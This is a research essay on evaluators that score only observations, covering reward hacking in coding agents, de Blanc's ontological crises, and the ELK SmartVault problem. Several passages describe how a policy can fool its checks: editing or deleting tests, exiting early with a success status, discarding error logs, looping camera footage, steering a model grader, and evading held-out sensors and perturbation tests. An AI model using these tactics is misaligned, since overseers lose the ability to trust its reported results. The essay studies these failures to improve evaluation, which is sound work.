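# Evaluators that see only observations, and the hidden mechanisms they cannot represent

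## Evaluators that score observations, and what they leave out

An observation-based evaluator scores an outcome from observations or outputs alone. Examples include a test suite that runs a program and prints "pass" or "fail", a person who judges a robot's work from a video, and a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Much of the training of AI agents relies on reinforcement learning, which uses the score as reward and makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system being trained is called the policy.

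Developers usually care about something behind the observation, such as software that works or a room that is clean. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains why they score observations instead. Ideally, an agent's utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes, would apply directly to the state of the environment. But agents can't access that state directly, and a utility function applied to a model of the environment is subject to the model's errors.

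Scoring only observations matters most when a policy's actions can change the observations without changing the outcome the evaluator is meant to measure. A hidden mechanism is a causal route from the actions to the observations that does not pass through that outcome. For example, a coding agent uses a hidden mechanism when it edits the test script instead of fixing the faulty program.

### The parts of the problem

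Five symbols are enough to state the problem:

- s is the state of the world, including the condition of any camera or test harness (the software that runs the tests and reports the results).
- o = O(s) is the observation that state s produces.
- R(o) is the evaluator's score, which depends on o and on nothing else.
- V(s) is the true value of the state, the thing the developers want.
- π is the policy, with its own model of how actions change s and how they change what O reports.

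*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses almost this set-up to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of behaviour and the system learns a reward from their choices. In the paper's version, the policy sees the whole state, while the human sees only o. The human forms a belief about which state produced o and rates o by the value expected under that belief. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) writes the observation as O(s; θ), where θ describes how the instrument relates to the features that matter and can be changed by actions. Including θ in s gives the same mathematics, but keeping it separate shows that a policy can act on the instrument as well as on the world.

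The phrase "its own model" implies more than success at the task. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network contains a world model only if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified state of the world. They point out that a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, yet it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. Their criteria also leave out how actions change the state, which would matter most for a policy that interferes with a harness. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a model, and using the fifth symbol means assuming that there is one.

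If O(s) = O(s'), then R(O(s)) = R(O(s')), however much V(s) and V(s') differ. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics chips. One run stops after installing the drivers. The other also attempts CUDA, fails, and discards the error message. Both leave the same log. The true values are 1 for the run that stopped and −4 − r for the run that hid its failure, where r is a penalty for hiding it. A human who assigns probability p to the hidden failure must score both runs at 1 − p(5 + r). Taking p = 0.1 and r = 1 as an illustration, both runs receive 0.4, while their true values are 1 and −5.

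So the score gives the policy no reason to choose s over s', or the reverse. If training also penalises long runs, the policy will favour the shorter route. Without such a penalty, the choice depends on chance, through the policy's initial tendencies and the randomness of its training.

When outcomes are uncertain, the tie can also lead the policy to avoid the right action. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions, a, b and c. Action c is the right one and usually produces the same observation as b, but a small share of attempts at c end up in the state that a leads to. If the learned reward favours the observation that b and c share, the policy takes b, which produces it every time. If the learned reward favours the other observation, the policy takes a. In both cases the policy takes the action that most reliably produces the favoured observation, so it never takes c, however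 the observations are rated.

### Missing information and missing variables

People who say that an evaluator "cannot represent" a hidden mechanism may mean either of two things, and a heated thermometer illustrates both.

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at the weather station of Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, used that station's readings to settle bets on the day's high. One trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered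 hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) published *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

A person who settles such bets from the daily high alone may know that a hairdryer can warm a thermometer, but she cannot tell from the number 22 whether one did. This is missing information, because the evaluator's model includes the mechanism but its observations do not show whether the mechanism operated. Further observations can help, as they did in Paris, where no other station in the area recorded the spike and humidity at the airport fell sharply at about the same moment.

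If someone holds a hairdryer under a living-room thermostat, the boiler switches off and the room goes cold. The thermostat models the house as one temperature and one threshold. Nothing in that model represents a hairdryer, so further readings would not lead the thermostat to infer one, and a second sensor across the room would only add another number to average. An evaluator has a missing variable when nothing in its model represents the mechanism, so no observation could lead it to infer that mechanism.

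Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows the difference between missing information and a missing variable. Let h be the proposition that the mechanism operated, and let o be the observation. Then P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o). If an evaluator lacks only information, P(h) is above zero, but o is about as likely with h as without it, so the belief hardly changes. A more informative observation would change it. An evaluator with no variable for the mechanism has no P(h) for any observation to update.

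The same organisation can have both problems. The people at Polymarket presumably knew that a hairdryer could heat a thermometer, yet the settlement rule used a single temperature reading and had no term for the source of the heat. A few days later the site began to settle Paris bets on readings from another airport, Le Bourget, which changed the thermometer but left the same gap in the rule.

The second sense is close to an older problem. An ontology is the set of states, objects and relations an agent uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal is defined in its old ontology and has no clear meaning in its new one.

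### A repair agent that reports its own success

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent repairs software bugs, and its score is the share of bugs for which the harness reports "tests pass". Under the agent's original policy, honest repair succeeds 60% of the time. A fixed bug always passes, and an unfixed bug passes by luck 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 bugs, the agent fixes 600, and 8 of the remaining 400 pass by luck, for a total of 608 passes. The evaluator learns from these records that P(fixed | pass) = 0.6/0.608, or about 98.7%, which makes the test excellent by ordinary standards.

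Further training then produces a policy that can make the harness report a pass 95% of the time without fixing anything.

| Per 1,000 bugs | Honest repair | Forged passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes reported | 608 | 950 |
| Score | 0.608 | 0.95 |
| Bugs fixed | 600 | 0 |
| Evaluator's P(fixed \| pass) | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Evaluator's estimate of bugs fixed | 600 | about 938 |

The score rises by more than half while the true value drops from 0.6 to 0, and the evaluator's confidence in each pass does not change. The 98.7% figure depends on both the test and the policy that generated the records. It was correct for that policy, but the evaluator has applied it to a policy for which the correct figure is zero. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian evaluator that knew exactly which policy it was judging would estimate that policy's average value correctly, however poor its observations.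 The error therefore lies in what the evaluator assumes about the policy. They reasonably call the condition of knowing the policy unrealistic, since someone who already knew that the policy forges passes would not need the test.

Adding the missing variable lets the evaluator represent forgery, but the pass record alone still can't settle whether the agent is forging passes. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 1% probability of forgery. Ten passes in a row are about 87 times more likely from the forger than from the honest agent, so the probability rises to about 47%. But the agent may instead have become better at its job. An honest agent that passes on 95% of bugs leaves exactly the same record as the forger, so once the evaluator allows for improvement, no number of passes changes the odds between these two explanations. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs information from outside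 the pass record, which gives it a reason to look inside the harness.

Real coding environments have this structure. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build them from a software repository as it stood before a known fix. They give the agent a description of the issue, then run hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Passing these tests is only an approximate sign that the agent's fix is correct. Known ways around the tests include modifying or deleting them, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status, which is close to what the imaginary agent does. All of these are reward hacking, the general term for scoring well without doing the intended task.

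Some reward hacks are harder to classify because the answer depends on what V is. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes models that earned reward by recovering existing solutions. On a task from Django, a framework for building websites, a model retrieved the official fix from the repository's version history and then changed the target function. The program may well work afterwards. If V is "the software works", the copied fix reaches the observation through the intended outcome and involves no hidden mechanism, but if V is "this agent can repair software", the fix bypasses the outcome entirely. The environments' developers removed the leaked solutions, and isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the final score.

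### What common evaluators omit

The same gap appears in evaluators that have little else in common. The table lists one omitted mechanism for each, though there could be many more.

| Evaluator | Input | A mechanism it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Test results and exit status | The program exits early with a success status |
| Learned reward model | The text of an answer, after training on users' ratings | The answer misreports a web page that the users never saw |
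| Human rater | A log of a terminal session | A command discards the error messages before they reach the log |
| Model grader (a language model that marks another model's work) | A transcript and marking instructions | Text in the transcript steers the grader towards a high mark |
| Physical sensor | A position, temperature or image | A fault or a nearby object changes the reading while the world stays as it was |

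The unit-test entry follows *Coding or Cheating?*, and the entries for reward models and human raters adapt cases from Lang and colleagues. The model-grader entry is hypothetical. For sensors, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

A learned reward model has the same blind spots as the people whose ratings trained it. If two states looked alike to the raters, their choices give the model no way to learn the difference, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. The omission is easier to repair with human raters, because a rater who reads an incomplete log can ask for the full one if she thinks to ask.

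### Four views of the gap

Researchers describe this gap in four ways. One is as an ontology mismatch, which means that two agents use different concepts to model the same world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts camera footage using a model whose variables may differ from those of its human overseers. A companion text, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists severe mismatches among the features that make the problem hard. But Christiano and colleagues also write that people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in a room, which seems to conflict with the idea that the human lacks the concept.

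Lang and colleagues' account does not depend on a difference in concepts. The human may have every relevant variable and still go wrong, because different states produce the same log. Everitt and colleagues emphasize the policy's influence and study reward tampering, which means getting more reward by changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* observes that training reinforces whatever earns reward. On the remaining, deflationary view, an exploit in present systems may therefore be mostly a learned shortcut that does not rely on a model of the harness.

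The repair agent fits all four descriptions, so a single incident of that kind cannot decide among them. They part on three questions:

1. Does the trained policy represent the hidden mechanism, or does it repeat behaviour that happened to earn reward? The mismatch view needs a policy that models the mechanism, and the shortcut view denies that present systems mostly do.
2. Can developers build an evaluator that notices tampering, and would it need more observations, new concepts, or an instrument out of the policy's reach?
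3. Does the evaluator lack a concept or only a fact? If it lacks only a fact, the gap may be dangerous without being an ontological crisis at all.

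## Why a goal defined on observations never loses its meaning

An ontological crisis can happen to a person as well as to a machine. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on a forum for rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on that faith. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. After switching to such a model, the agent can't rank outcomes until it has some way to translate its goal.

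An observation-based evaluator doesn't have this problem because it scores observations, and the list of possible observations stays the same whatever anyone learns about their causes. De Blanc considered this solution but rejected it. He instead proposed a method for translating goals, which handles tampering badly.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor symbol. Chance may enter at both points. Two sorts of matrix describe such a model completely:

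- The transition matrix Tˣ, one for each action x, has a column for every current state, and the column lists the probabilities of the next states.
- The output matrix A has a column for every state, and the column lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in that state.

Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. De Blanc assumes both models share the same actions and sensor symbols.

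The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each old state. To extend U to the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ. For example, if φ maps a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.7.

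He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical up to renaming, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. To get this, he introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can be used to simulate the other. φ translates a state in the new model into the old one, T₀ˣ predicts the effect of action x, and φ⁻¹ translates the prediction back. The result, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. In the same way, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The translations should also approximately preserve sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

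Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how close they are. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)). It equals zero when the two agree, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. When P is certain of one outcome, the divergence is just −ln of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

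Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In the paper, the last two terms have an extra φ⁻¹ before A₀φ and an extra φ before A₁φ⁻¹. Those products are undefined in the paper's example, where φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀φ has three rows, so the formula above follows the verbal description.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In that example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

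De Blanc searched for φ with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The program found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
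| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program maps the ends to the ends and splits the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The translated goal is worth 1 at the right end of the longer corridor and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds well at the ends, but the middle place of the five has only a 0.276 probability of coming back as itself.

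Colthurst (2013) objected that translating a goal makes utility jump suddenly where the new model's states cross from one old state to the next. Someone replied that φ maps states to probabilities, so utility can change gradually. For example, if the agent's goal had been the third of the four old places, the translated utility would be 0.496 at the new middle place and 1 at the place to its right.

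The corridor is an easy test, though, because the agent can recognise its goal location from a single observation. In both the old model and the new one, only the right end produces the symbol for "right end". A method that only matched sensor symbols would also have found the right end.

### The way out through percepts

De Blanc says a simpler way to avoid the crisis is to define utility entirely on percepts, the inputs that reach the agent's sensors, because the set of possible percept sequences is one part of the ontology that does not change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way and maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. According to *Ontology identification*, it would be much harder to make a version of AIXI pursue diamonds, because there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside the programs it uses to predict its inputs.

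The repair agent's evaluator has the same protection. Suppose the policy learns that the harness is an ordinary script and that one edit can make it print "pass". The word "pass" is still on the evaluator's list and still raises the score, so the score is still defined. This is the strongest objection to calling the gap an ontological crisis, because in a crisis the goal loses its meaning, whereas R(o) keeps its meaning even as it stops tracking V(s).

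The protection depends on the sensors staying the same. If the developers replace a camera with a depth scanner, the old scoring rule has no entry for the new readings, and de Blanc leaves this problem open. A tampering policy doesn't cause this problem, because it produces observations that the rule already scores, but in a different way.

He rejects goals of this kind because an agent's builders care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put the changes into the utility function than leave them to "an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate". He objects to the choice of goal but accepts that the goal is well defined. A percept-based goal therefore avoids the ontological crisis but leaves the agent with a reason to tamper with that external system.

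De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) argues that an agent's goals need not be defined on its observations. Some people think they must be, because an agent has access only to its own mind and so can choose only between anticipated experiences. De Blanc answers that the calculation takes place in the agent's present mind, but its inputs can be any feature of the futures the agent predicts, such as the number of people alive in them. One reader supported him with an example in which your friend is dying and you must choose between two pills. Pill A cures the friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. Most people would presumably choose pill A, though pill B offers the better experiences.

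Another reader defended the percept view by arguing that an agent has to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions, so any goal about the world that it can calculate is already a function of perceptions. That is right about the evidence an agent has when it chooses, but it doesn't make the two pills equal. The person choosing predicts both futures from what she knows before taking either pill, and she knows that the conversations after pill B will be hallucinations.

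She also knows which pill she took, whereas an evaluator that sees only observations is not given the agent's actions. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), if an agent learns its model of the environment from its actions and observations, a utility function on that model must therefore depend on both. The histories "tampered, then saw a diamond" and "waited, then saw a diamond" differ, but an observation-based evaluator receives only "saw a diamond" in each case.

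### What the method does with a looped camera

If goals defined on percepts encourage tampering, the natural remedy is a goal about the world that the agent translates into the terms of each improved model. De Blanc did not test his method on a policy that learns to deceive a camera. The calculation below, which is not from his paper, applies his formula to an invented case.

A camera monitors a diamond. In the old model, the diamond is either present or gone, the camera always shows which, and the two actions, "wait" and "tamper", change nothing. The new model adds a state in which the diamond is gone and the camera plays a loop of old footage.

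| Model | State | Camera shows | After "wait" | After "tamper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Present | Diamond | Present | Present |
| Old | Gone | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| New | Present | Diamond | Present | Looped |
| New | Gone | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| New | Looped (diamond gone) | Diamond | Looped | Looped |

The old utility function assigns 1 to "present" and 0 to "gone". The map with the least divergence sends both the new "present" and "looped" to the old "present", and "gone" to "gone". The translated goal therefore gives full value to an empty stand behind a looped camera. The agent is indifferent between keeping the diamond and losing it this way, so any small advantage to tampering would lead it to tamper.

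The total divergence is about 2.25 nats, and all of it comes from one ambiguity. The old "present" corresponds to two new states, so φ⁻¹ has to divide probability between them. Four transitions in the new model end in one of those two states. Waiting from "present" ends in "present", while waiting from "looped", tampering from "present" and tampering from "looped" all end in "looped". The divergence is therefore smallest when φ⁻¹ assigns 1/4 to "present" and 3/4 to "looped", which gives −ln(1/4) − 3 ln(3/4) = 4 ln 4 − 3 ln 3, or about 2.25. If φ sent "looped" to "gone" instead, the divergence would be infinite, because the old model would assign probability 0 to the picture of a diamond and the new model assigns it probability 1.

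We can explain the result more generally with the output matrices. In the old model the camera always shows the true state, so A₀ is the identity matrix and A₀φ equals φ. Making A₀φ close to A₁ therefore makes φ close to A₁, the matrix of what the camera shows in each new state. Here φ equals A₁, so the translated utility of a state is the probability that the camera shows a diamond in that state. The method has turned a goal about the diamond into a goal about the picture, which is the kind of goal de Blanc wanted to avoid.

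In the 2011 forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the method uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different answers when P and Q are swapped. A different measure would not help here. Suppose the method instead counted errors among the fifteen predictions that the two models make about each other's transitions and outputs. A map that sends "looped" to "present" can make as few as one error, but any map that sends "looped" to "gone" makes at least five.

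The difficulty comes from requiring that names not matter. Suppose "tamper" merely switches on a lamp behind the camera, and the third state is "diamond present, lamp on". The lamp stays on, and the camera still shows a diamond. Every matrix is the same as before, but the right translation of the third state is now "present". Any method that uses only the matrices must treat the lamp and the loop alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. This case supports the worry of another reader in the thread, who thought that a search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" given how many hard philosophical problems stood in the way.

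More structure, such as an extra action, can separate the two cases. In the old model, the action "restart the camera" changes nothing. In the new model, it ends the loop, so "looped" becomes "gone" and the empty stand appears, but it has no effect on the lamp. With this action included, the formula maps "looped" to "present" with a probability of about 0.82 and to "gone" with about 0.18. The agent now has a reason to leave the camera alone, but it still values the empty stand at about four-fifths of a diamond.

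### Agents that never change their ontology

De Blanc's agent moves from one ontology to another. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that an AI can never do this if its designers write its prior and its utility function in the same ontology. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to its hypotheses before it sees any evidence, and no evidence can add a hypothesis that the prior leaves out. When surprising data arrive, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, explains them in the old terms. In both cases its utility function applies without change, though it may no longer correspond to the world as the designers intended.

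The argument is sound for that kind of agent, and it fits de Blanc's practical proposal better than it might seem. He expects programmers to give the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies and to translate the utility function into all of them before they turn the agent on. Such an agent would never face a crisis while running. But the programmers would still have to do the translation, and an error like the one with the looped camera would be in the utility function from the start.

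Another forum contributor suggested deliberately anchoring an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build any models, but it could assign value only through the concepts it began with. This keeps the goal meaningful, but the agent faces the same choice as before, because it must still count the looped state as either "present" or "gone".

A frozen evaluator, one that the developers stop updating while the policy goes on training, is anchored in this way by default. Recall the repair agent that forged 950 passes on 1,000 bugs. Both of the commenter's outcomes are possible here, depending on what the evaluator takes as fixed:

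- If it assumes that honest repair always succeeds 60% of the time, it expects about 608 passes, give or take 15. A count of 950 is some 22 standard deviations too high, so the evaluator is badly confused.
- If it lets the success rate vary, it solves 0.02 + 0.98r = 0.95 and concludes that r, the share of bugs really fixed, is about 0.949. In its terms the agent has become very good at its job.

The more flexible evaluator shows less confusion but is no less wrong, since the true number of fixed bugs is zero. Developers could at least look for confusion as a warning sign, but it is unreliable, because a policy that forged passes on only 61% of the bugs would cause none under either assumption.

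Most frozen evaluators have no hypotheses about the world. A test suite compares outputs with expected values. A reward model with fixed weights returns a number for any text it receives, and unless the developers add some measure of uncertainty, that number doesn't show whether the input is unusual. Near the end of his paper, de Blanc suggests giving an agent a single model with utilities for only some of the model's states, and having the agent generalise to the rest. Reward models already generalise in a similar way from answers that people have rated, but they do so over observations rather than states.

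The evaluator has no ontological crisis because its ontology never changes. The policy's ontology may change a great deal during training, but the score it is trained on does not refer to that ontology, and ordinary training has no step that translates the evaluator's scoring rule into the policy's new model. A policy might come to pursue goals defined on its own model, and it could then face a crisis in de Blanc's sense.

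## The view that the gap is a mismatch between two models of the world

In a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, Christiano and colleagues assume that a capable system's model already contains the facts people need, such as whether a camera still shows the real room. They look for a training method that makes the system report those facts, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. On this view, an evaluator fails because nobody has translated the concepts in the system's model into human ones, a step that ordinary training lacks.

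### The SmartVault

In their running example, the owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. She can watch the room through a camera, but she can't work all the actuators herself, so an AI does it as follows:

1. A predictor takes recent footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow.
2. A second model, which has learned from people's ratings of such videos, scores the predicted footage.
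3. A search procedure repeats this for many sequences and carries out the one with the highest score.

Suppose the search finds a sequence of actions that plays old footage to the camera in a loop and leaves the door open to a thief. An accurate predictor outputs a video of a diamond on its pedestal, which gets a top score, and the AI carries out the plan. No part of the system needs to intend to deceive anyone, because the search selects for good-looking video whether or not the diamond is still there.

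Unlike an evaluator that sees only footage, the people who rate these videos also see the sequence of actions. For simple sequences, that is enough. But the search can find sequences too complicated for anyone to follow, and a long list of actuator commands doesn't show which one starts the loop. This is the main reason to suspect a mismatch of models, because the raters have the relevant data but can't tell what it means.

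To forecast what the camera shows after such a sequence, the predictor must represent, in some form, that the picture no longer comes from the room. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but one sign of it they list is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the tampering and so improves its predictions. If the predictor does know about the tampering, people would not need to understand the trick. They could ask whether the video shows what is happening in the room, and reject any plan that gets the answer "no".

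### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

A reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor, would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. People would train it on situations they are sure about, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope it keeps answering truthfully in situations they can't follow.

To test this hope on paper, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both make inferences with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. It gives a probability for each value of a variable, given the values of the variables that point to it. The predictor's net may have variables for anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes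 probabilities for everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. The human's net has its own variables. She sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the rest, and answers questions using the relevant variables.

Christiano and colleagues concede that real neural networks are messier than this, but they argue that a sound training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor is this tidy.

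The training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what lies at each point in space. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the part that the predictor has just forecast, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

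Let s be a state of the predictor's model, and let O(s) now include the actions as well as the footage. Let c(s) be the state of the human's model that correctly describes s, and let h(o) be the state she infers from o. The direct translator answers from c(s), and the human simulator answers from h(O(s)). People choose training cases that they can judge correctly, so h(O(s)) = c(s) in every training case. Both reporters therefore get every training question right, and measuring their errors can't distinguish them. They give different answers when the camera plays a loop, because the diamond is gone in c(s) but safe in h(O(s)).

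The human simulator gives the same answers for any two states with the same O(s), so a search that relies on it is again scoring only observations. Labelling mistakes would make matters worse, because the human simulator copies them and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they see several ways to reduce it, such as penalising only those answers that people are confident are wrong. Even with perfect labels, the simulator and the direct translator are still tied in training.

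### A feature that the human can see but not interpret

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in an appendix. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some range of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The camera therefore shows a diamond about 2% of the time.

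Some action sequences have an innocuous-looking feature, X. For instance, the vault's computer may repeatedly read one memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera's output. The predictor's model includes this mechanism and gives P(tampering | X) = 49%. The human can see X too but doesn't know its significance, so her P(tampering | X) is 1%. Both models give a genuine defence of the diamond a 1% chance.

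Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the camera showing a diamond. In each of those cases, the human simulator computes what the human would think. The human considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations of the picture, so each gets a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%.

| Chance, given X | Direct translator | Human's own model | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
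| Camera shows a diamond | about 50% | about 2% | about 50% |
| Tampering | 49% | 1% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Tampering and diamond safe | about 0.5% | 0.01% | about 0.25% |

Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for the last entry, but the formula they give leads to about half of that.

Suppose the search chooses actions by the reported chance that the diamond is safe. The human simulator reports about 1% for a typical action and 25% for an action with X, though the diamond is no safer. Ratings of the raw video would favour X by the same factor of 25, since the camera shows a diamond 50% of the time with X and 2% of the time without it. Using the human simulator therefore doesn't reduce the incentive to tamper. The direct translator reports 1% in both cases, which removes that incentive.

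These numbers could also help detect the human simulator. If tampering and safety were independent, its own probabilities would give a 6% chance of both, but it reports a much lower chance because either one explains the observations without the other. Training could penalise a reporter for such negative correlations. A more elaborate bad reporter could avoid the penalty by finding these correlations and adjusting its answers to offset them. To do that, it would have to know where the human's expectations are wrong, and finding out by running the full predictor many times would take a lot of compute. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors, and running it would take negligible extra compute if the predictor is a trillion times larger.

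The human in this case has a variable for tampering and can see X, but her model lacks the connection between them. An ontology includes relations as well as objects, so this counts as a mismatch, though a milder one than a missing concept. More footage wouldn't supply the connection. If she noticed that X makes pictures of a safe diamond 25 times more common, she could infer that X helps somehow, but not whether it helps the defence or the tampering.

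### Sensors that the predictor never sees

An owner who distrusts one camera can install others. She might keep their readings out of the predictor's training and show them only to the people who label answers, so that the labelers can catch tampering the first camera misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how these held-out sensors could fail. A human simulator could predict the readings of all the sensors, including the held-out ones, and work out what a person would conclude from them. Its answers would again match all the labels. This need not take much more computation than before, because the AI may detect the extra sensors or infer their positions from the owner's past choices. It can also include predicted readings for sensors that may not exist.

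Each new sensor makes O(s) more detailed, so fewer states look alike. That may be enough in practice, but in the worst case a safe state and a disastrous one still look alike, and a powerful search for outcomes that look good may find the disastrous one.

Another proposal is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people could get predicted readings for thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But the training data would come only from sensors that exist. If a well-informed model were given a description of one that doesn't, it might infer that somebody had entered false data, and its output would then contain no information about the room. Some tampering might also defeat every possible sensor. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that dismantle the objects in the room and imitate them so well that a person who broke an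 imitation egg would hear it crack and see the yolk.

People could also ask a second AI to propose an experiment that would expose a deception. But the experiment might itself tamper with the vault and produce alarming evidence where nothing was wrong. Exposing an old deception may take fewer steps than staging a new one, in which case the number of steps would distinguish them. The Center replies with a case in which an AI can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering so that exposing it takes N steps. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes only 10, and the test works. After 1,100 steps, exposure takes 100, which is as long as the shortest tampering from scratch. With any more tampering, the vault would look safer than one that nobody had touched.

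Another way to detect hidden tampering is to look for its resemblance to obvious tampering. If an AI has to specify the picture that a hacked camera will show, then a slightly different sequence of actions should produce an absurd picture, which would reveal the tampering. This fails if small changes to the actions prevent the tampering altogether. For example, an AI might begin by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any slightly different plan would then leave the AI without power and the camera showing what is really there.

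The Center claims only that such failures are possible and allows that the hopes behind these proposals may hold in practice. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system is in an unstable position.

### Teaching the human a better model

The two reporters do equally well because people label only what they understand, so labels from someone who understands more might distinguish them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this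 case wrong, but one that checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right. That second reporter still reasons entirely within the human's model, so it would miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

AI assistants could perhaps teach people that physics, and Christiano and colleagues suppose that the assistants are honest and work well. But people and predictors learn in different ways. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may find a good predictor of how proteins fold with far fewer resources than anyone would need to build a system that also explains why a given protein folds as it does. They want a method that takes few resources beyond those needed to train the predictor, and within that limit people may never catch up with the predictor.

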